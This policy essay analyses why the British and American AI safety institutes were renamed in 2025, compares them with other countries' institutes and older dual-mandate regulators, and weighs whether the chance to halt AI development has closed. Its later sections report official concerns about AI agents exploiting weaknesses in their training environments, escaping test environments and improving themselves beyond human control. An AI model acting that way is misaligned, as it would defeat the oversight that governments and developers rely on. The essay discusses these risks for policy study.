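In Munich and in his letter to Onwurah, Kyle cited as evidence a clear upward trend over 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most for national security. The 18 months before February 2025 began in August 2023, before the institute existed, and the institute had been measuring those capabilities since it was founded. Rising risk is a good reason for a government to run such an institute, but it doesn't explain why the name changed in February 2025.

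The published tests do not show a sudden jump in late 2024 either, since o1 and the upgraded Claude performed about as well as their rivals. Kyle had seen unpublished results, which may have been more alarming. He also warned of new risks from agents that work with little human instruction, and events in 2026 supported his warning. But that risk comes from the models themselves, so it fits "safety" at least as well as "security".

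Evidence explains the criminal misuse team, because AI-generated abuse imagery and fraud using faked video were growing quickly, and a government that had noticed would want someone to study them. Evidence does not explain the exclusion of bias well, because the evidence that AI systems discriminate had not weakened.

In the US, Lutnick cited no test results. In the Commerce Department statement, he complained about the misuse of national security, which would be odd if new evidence about national security had just persuaded him to change the institute's mandate.

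Events a year later are a better test, because the president and the commerce secretary stayed the same while the models improved. In May 2026, soon after Mythos Preview showed what AI could do in hacking, CAISI signed its three new testing agreements. The day before, reporters had learned that the administration was considering checks on new models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of fast innovation without guardrails. It also noted that CAISI had kept testing models, although people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration at the start of Trump's term.

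So evidence could change this administration's policy, but it pushed that policy further along the course set in 2025, not back towards 2023. In June, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) judged that Trump's latest order was mainly about cybersecurity and national security, not safety in the broader sense, and that it relied on voluntary cooperation. New evidence seems to have determined how much the White House cared about testing, but politics had already determined the purpose of the tests.

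### Institutes in other countries

Other governments were setting up similar bodies while the UK and the US were renaming theirs. The table shows each body's initial name in English, the main aims its government announced, and whether it belongs to the international network.

| Place | Name | Announced or launched | Stated aims | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European AI Office | January 2024 | Apply the AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models; support trustworthy AI | Yes |
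| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Develop methods and standards for evaluating AI safety | Yes |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Fill gaps in the science of AI safety, such as testing and safe design | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Study the risks of advanced AI and help government reduce them | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Evaluate AI risks; help Korean companies manage them and compete | Yes |
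| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Research safety for Indian languages, data and social conditions | No |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI | January 2025 | Analyse risks to national security; support regulation; evaluate models | Yes |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Monitor and test new AI capabilities and share information on harms | Yes |

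Six of the eight institutes put "safety" in the name, and four of those six did so after Trump's election. Canada and South Korea launched theirs in the month of the election, and India announced its own ten days after the inauguration. Governments could still use the word after Trump's return, even if they wanted good relations with him.

Australia's choice of the word "safety" is the most telling. It announced its institute nine months after the British renaming and five months after the American one, so its ministers knew that both allies had dropped the word. Australia also shares intelligence with the UK and the US, and is more likely than most countries to hear about dangerous capabilities. If evidence of cyber and weapons risks had made "safety" the wrong word, the Australians should have been among the first to notice.

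Australia's choice to call its institute Safety, while the UK's is called Security, has evidently done little to hinder their cooperation. In May 2026 the two countries signed a memorandum in Canberra to share information on frontier AI, develop good practice in evaluation and exchange staff. According to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will track how AI could be used in cyber-attacks and how it could help defenders, and work on principles for making AI behave as intended. The headline mentions only security, but the text mentions both safety and security.

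The South Korean government wanted its institute to help local companies compete and still called it a safety institute, so an interest in competitiveness does not by itself lead to a change of name. France put *sécurité* in its institute's name two weeks before Kyle's announcement and gave it national security work from the start. But the French word covers much of what English divides between "safety" and "security", and the government also gave the institute a role in applying regulation. France had also signed the Paris declaration that Britain refused to sign, so it did not choose the word to please Washington.

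The comparison across countries has a weakness that favours the evidence explanation. By early 2025, the UK and US institutes were the ones that had published pre-release tests of leading American models. If private test results were frightening, those two governments would have known first, and both changed their institutes' mandates. They were also the most exposed to American politics, since one was the American government and the other's testers depended on American companies. The comparison can't separate the effect of early access to test results from the effect of political exposure, because no country had one without the other.

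### The network drops the word

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members agreed to the change in San Diego, at a meeting CAISI hosted alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK became the network's coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and reported that the ten members stayed the same.

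*Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) groups the network's renaming with the earlier ones. That is fair, although the UK had replaced "safety" with "security", while the network chose "measurement", NIST's traditional business and a word none of the ten governments could object to. Several members still had "safety" in their own names, so the word was not a problem for them. The United States, which had founded the network and was its host in San Diego, had publicly rejected it.

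According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests. The British account of the network discusses trust, which Kanishka Narayan called "a necessity" and the foundation of progress. A neutral name makes it easier for the ten governments to share a technical programme when their purposes differ.

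The international network also seems to have been renamed to protect it, since it might otherwise have lost the US as a member, though no member has said so. Even if the renaming protected the network, its published work has narrowed. The first meeting spent much of its time on synthetic content, while the paper that followed the San Diego meeting was about good practice in automated evaluations. The group later met in Seoul to continue that work, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

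### Which explanation fits which country

The change of government in the US best explains the UK's decision, which came 25 days after Trump's inauguration. Labour's own election would suggest a stronger institute with a legal basis. Kyle's actions also fit the explanation that the renaming was meant to protect the institute. It faced no threat at home, but its access to American models and its partnership with the US institute needed protecting, as did Britain's wider standing in Washington. As this explanation predicts, the work on weapons and loss of control continued under the new name, and the institute dropped only the subject that annoyed Republicans most. Advocates of AI oversight were prepared to accept this compromise. MacKenzie reports in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that Brad Carson said the title could change so long as the work went on.

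The one serious objection is that Kyle would have changed the name sooner or later, and that Trump's return affected only the date and the presentation. The government denied following the US, and Kyle's claim that the institute had always been about security is partly true. The evidence can't rule out this objection, but it makes it hard to believe that Washington had no influence at all.

In the US, the change of government explains more than any other factor. It accounts for the date, the language NIST copied from Trump's order, and the removal of work on societal harms, which Cruz had attacked before the election. Competition explains the tasks that were not in the 2024 House bill and why the administration wanted to keep a testing body. The wish to protect the institute by renaming it explains the House bill and perhaps the leaked draft, but by June the people who might have wanted this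 no longer controlled the text. New evidence had little influence in 2025 but became an important factor in 2026.

Two renamings are limited evidence for why the mandates changed, and they are not independent, because the British one was partly a response to events in Washington and the network's was probably a response to both. Several possible causes also coincided. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, so their timing cannot show which one made officials think harder about China. Motives are even harder to establish, because ministers have good reason not to admit that they chose a name to please a foreign government. Drafts of Lutnick's statement from the last days of May, or the advice that Kyle's officials gave him between November and February, would settle more than further comparisons.

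A future election could also help show what caused the American change. If a Democratic president keeps the centre's instructions to measure foreign rivals and resist foreign rules, competition with China will look like the main cause, and Trump like only the first president to act on it. If that president drops those instructions but keeps the testing work, the change of government will have been the cause.

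## What the speed of the change shows about slowing or stopping AI development

The institutes were renamed within two years of their founding. That speed worries people who hope governments will slow or stop AI development if it becomes too dangerous, because official testers who take on a national purpose so soon may be of little use by the time the danger arrives. The worry combines a measurement of how fast the institutes changed with a prediction about how the change affects the chance of a halt.

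### Counting the days

The table counts calendar days between pairs of dates. 2024 was a leap year, so the year after each founding date has 366 days.

| From | To | Arithmetic | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute launched, 2 November 2023 | Renamed, 14 February 2025 | 366 + 104 | 470 |
| US institute announced, 1 November 2023 | Renamed, 3 June 2025 | 366 + 214 | 580 |
| Labour took office, 5 July 2024 | UK renaming | 215 + 9 | 224 |
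| Trump took office, 20 January 2025 | UK renaming | 11 + 14 | 25 |
| Trump took office | US renaming | 11 + 28 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 3 | 134 |
| First US renaming | Trump's order on "Super Intelligence", 29 September 2026 | 365 + 118 | 483 |

How long the American institute kept its name depends on which date counts as its founding. If that date is 7 February 2024, when Raimondo named the first director, the institute kept its name for 482 days, about as long as the British one.

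The number of days from founding to renaming also depends partly on when elections fall. The US institute spent the first 446 of its 580 days under Biden and the last 134 under Trump. If Biden had set it up in his first year, the interval would have been more than three years. The 134 days are a better guide to how fast a government can redirect such a body when it wants to. The 25 days between Trump's inauguration and the British renaming probably understate the time ministers took, since they must have begun preparing earlier.

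The second American change came without a change of government. Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, the date on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*, used the new term by the following afternoon. The order covers official correspondence, websites and reports, but does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. A government can therefore change a label in a day without changing anything the label refers to. The speed of a renaming shows how fast ministers can make announcements, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast scientists change what they do.

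### Older bodies with two duties

Several older American agencies had to both promote an industry and keep it safe. Their mandates also changed, but towards safety, and much longer after they were founded.

| Body | Held both duties from | Mandate changed | Interval | What came before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | August 1954 | October 1974 | 20 years | Criticism of its safety work; an oil crisis |
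| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | August 1958 | October 1996 | 38 years | An airliner crash that killed 110 people |
| Minerals Management Service | January 1982 | May 2010 | 28 years | An oil rig explosion that killed 11 people |

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, mainly to take over the wartime bomb programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission to encourage the new industry and license it. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own scientists, were accusing it of neglecting reactor safety. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate energy agency. Safety was only part of the reason, because Congress also wanted the energy agency in response to the 1973 oil embargo.

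The FAA had a similar pair of duties, to promote aviation and to keep it safe. After ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida on 11 May 1996, Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's main duties and made safety its highest priority. President Bill Clinton signed the law 151 days after the crash. The agency still had to encourage and develop civil aviation, so this change, like the renamings of 2025, was partly a change in wording.

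The Minerals Management Service is the closest parallel to the AI institutes because it too began without a law establishing it. James Watt, the interior secretary, created it by order in 1982. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and regulated their safety. Ken Salazar, then the interior secretary, ordered the service split into three on 19 May 2010, 29 days after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

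The lack of a statute made it possible to change the institutes quickly, but these cases suggest that it doesn't fully explain the speed. The Minerals Management Service also had no statute, and it lasted 28 years before a minister with a strong reason to act changed it within a month. The AI institutes were new, had few defenders and dealt with a subject that had become politically contentious, and these facts probably matter as much as their legal form.

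The comparison is also biased, because these three agencies are well known for having been reformed. An agency that drifts quietly towards the industry it oversees may have no date on which its mandate changed. A move towards safety can also be reversed. In July 2024, Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. In May 2025, 11 days before Lutnick announced CAISI, Trump ordered a wider reform of the commission to speed up reactor approvals. Both parties were willing to pull a safety regulator back towards growth, though they did so nearly 50 years after Congress created it.

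All three agencies had the power to halt some industry activity. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission was not taking proper account of environmental damage, as the law required. Although the commission also had a duty to promote nuclear power, it largely stopped licensing reactors for about a year and a half while it rewrote its rules. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted new deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the ban within a month, but Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued another, which he lifted that October.

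Congress could give AI safety to an independent commission, as it did for nuclear safety in 1974, but that might work less well now. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that the Supreme Court's decisions in *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to AI companies and collect fees from companies that opt in. Developers that joined could not choose their own auditors, but a developer could presumably still decline to join.

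### The argument for an early closing

The pessimistic case about a halt has six steps:

1. Governments rely on official testers to learn whether frontier AI is becoming dangerous.
2. Official testers turn towards national advantage within a couple of years.
3. Testers who serve national advantage will not warn that development should stop.
4. Without that warning, governments will not stop development until a disaster makes the danger visible.
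5. After such a disaster it will be too late to stop.
6. The chance to stop therefore closes before any visible disaster, soon after the testers turn.

Several people have made parts of this argument, but nobody seems to have published the whole of it in this form. Carvão and colleagues come closest to the claim about testers, since they treated the American renaming as a sign of a deeper change in national priorities, but they were writing about those priorities rather than a halt to AI development.

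Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a plan under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they remain unconvinced. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

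Some people inside the companies also thought that governments lacked a way to slow AI. In July 2026, nearly 14 months after Lutnick's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to do so if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their request makes sense only if they thought there was still time to act.

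### Whether governments depend on their testers

Neither institute could ever halt a model, so the renamings did not remove a power to stop AI development. This is the most common reply to the worry, and it answers its crudest form. It does not refute the six steps, which concern warnings, because an adviser can give a warning without having the power to halt a model.

The British government depends on its AI institute, but the US government hardly depends on CAISI. Burnham took his warning of November 2026 largely from the UK institute. When the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable, CAISI played only a minor part in the decision, and officials were willing to act on what they learned elsewhere. The American renaming is therefore less dangerous than it looks, because the institute had little influence to lose.

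### Whether the testers turned

The US institute's official purposes moved towards national advantage within 580 days of its founding. The case for a similar shift is much weaker for Britain, which did not instruct its institute to measure rivals or resist foreign rules. The UK's AI Security Institute published more work on loss of control after the renaming, and it still writes on its home page that governments must ensure advanced AI is "safe, secure and beneficial".

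The Center for AI Policy, which feared that the British change might dangerously narrow the institute's work, conceded that a name change can be just a name change. It also pointed out that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. A government working in Chinese could not have made the British name change, though it could still have dropped the work on bias. Brookings, the Washington think tank, read the new name as a possible turn from existential risk to more immediate dangers such as weapons and hacking. But the institute kept working on existential risk, so even careful readers misread the name.

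The British institute still faces pressure to serve national advantage, some of it from its supporters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry in AI assurance, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They propose that the institute help set requirements for government purchases and keep developing Inspect, its open-source testing software, which they expect to give British firms "a distinct advantage". They acknowledge that this would take a deliberate political decision to widen the mandate. The proposal resembles CAISI's work with federal buyers, and it didn't require a name change.

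The 2026 Budget also shows that the UK, at least, can increase funding for both promoting AI and checking it. Besides the extra £120 million for the institute, it includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, and another £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The claim that testing institutes change direction quickly therefore holds only for one country's official aims.

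### Whether the testers fell silent

A recent letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, is a strong British counterexample to the third step. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. They also wrote that current safety techniques had serious limits, and that there was no reliable evidence these would be good enough for much more capable systems.

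A body that had given up on addressing risk for national advantage would not have written this. But in the passages that reporters quoted, the directors described a danger without recommending a halt, and Burnham didn't ask for one either. 10 Downing Street listed four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and use of AI for good.

CAISI's successor has also kept working on the subject. In October, the centre and its partner agencies issued guidance on incidents during AI training. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, their definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, because the agent was in a sense following orders. This isolates the risk that comes from the model itself.

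The agencies advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, and to start or resume training only when their leaders are satisfied with a risk assessment. This is in effect official advice to pause under some conditions, though the company decides when they apply. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre also requested comments on 24 November on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain by using AI. But it still released no results about particular models.

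That gap matters more for a halt than the guidance does, because the public cannot learn from general testing advice that a particular model is too dangerous to release. The tests also have limits. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI agent evaluation, said there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even for a simple job such as booking a flight. He said older methods check only whether the booking is correct and miss a serious mistake made along the way.

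The third step is therefore wrong about what testers will find, but only partly wrong about what people will hear. British testers found danger, and their government published the warning. American testers may have found as much, but the White House is closer to their work, so a warning from them might stay private. Even a frank warning would rest on immature tests.

### Whether governments wait for a disaster

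Governments held back models in 2026, before anyone could point to an AI disaster comparable to a plane crash or a reactor accident. AI agents had broken into real organisations, but those attacks were a warning that people could survive and study. Congress also acted early when it split the Atomic Energy Commission more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American commercial nuclear plant.

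But the 2026 restrictions concerned the release of finished models and who could use them. A halt to development would mean stopping companies from training models or from using them to build better ones, and no government did that. Westover's criticism of plans that only block deployment applies here too, since a thief could steal a company's methods and use them to do harm even if the company never released a dangerous model.

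The same restrictions also suggest that pursuing national advantage does not always lead to inaction, because the rule on Mythos and Fable seems to have been partly meant to keep a lead. Officials who restrict their own companies' exports for that reason could do so for years and still want the fastest possible development at home. National advantage therefore gives a government some reasons to restrict AI but also a powerful reason not to stop developing it.

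Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave that reason openly on 30 November, the day Burnham spoke to MPs. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wanted laws to slow development. They would require a risk assessment before training, let the government block unsafe models, and possibly make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The laws would apply to Anthropic's rivals as well as to Anthropic, and Amodei may have commercial reasons for preferring a slowdown to a ban.

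Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thought slowing down was not enough and promoted a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. President Trump was far from either position. In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But about 18 months after the American renaming, members of Congress and the head of a leading AI company were discussing legal limits on development itself. That the debate became more serious after the renaming suggests the renaming had not ended the chance to halt development.

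The fourth step fails for restrictions on release but remains untested for a halt to development, since no government has tried one either before or after a disaster.

### Whether a visible disaster comes too late

Lawmakers and ministers changed the FAA and the Minerals Management Service only after people had died, but both changes were still worth making. An airliner crash kills the people on one plane, and investigators then have time to study the wreckage and to inspect or ground thousands of other aircraft. Much harm from AI may be limited in the same way. A fraud campaign, a hacked ministry or an agent that escapes its test environment can alarm a government while leaving it able to respond.

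If people lost control of a system that improved itself faster than they could follow, the first unmistakable evidence might arrive after they could no longer stop it. The UK institute's letter is a reason to take this possibility seriously, though the letter stresses how uncertain its conclusions are. The main question is whether AI will fail in small, recoverable steps or in one step that nobody can undo, and the speed of the two renamings is not evidence either way.

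Westover also argues that better testing may not solve the problem, because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve models, and official approval might then make a dangerous project look acceptable. This applies to an institute with a perfect safety mandate as much as to CAISI's successor. The claim that a visible disaster comes too late is therefore the most serious part of the argument, and the part that depends least on what governments did to their institutes.

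The British testers did not fall silent, and governments did act before a disaster, so it is wrong to conclude that the chance to halt AI development closes soon after the testers' mandates change. The speed that worries pessimists could also help reverse the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that British testers regained access to American models 17 days after Politico reported the White House's request to withhold them. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar took 29 days to break up the Minerals Management Service, and a future commerce secretary could redirect the US centre as quickly.

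The larger obstacle to a halt is that neither the US nor China has much reason to stop unless it can check that the other has stopped. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to consider working on verification, with help from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. But the institute would need American and Chinese companies to cooperate, and it has no legal power over either.
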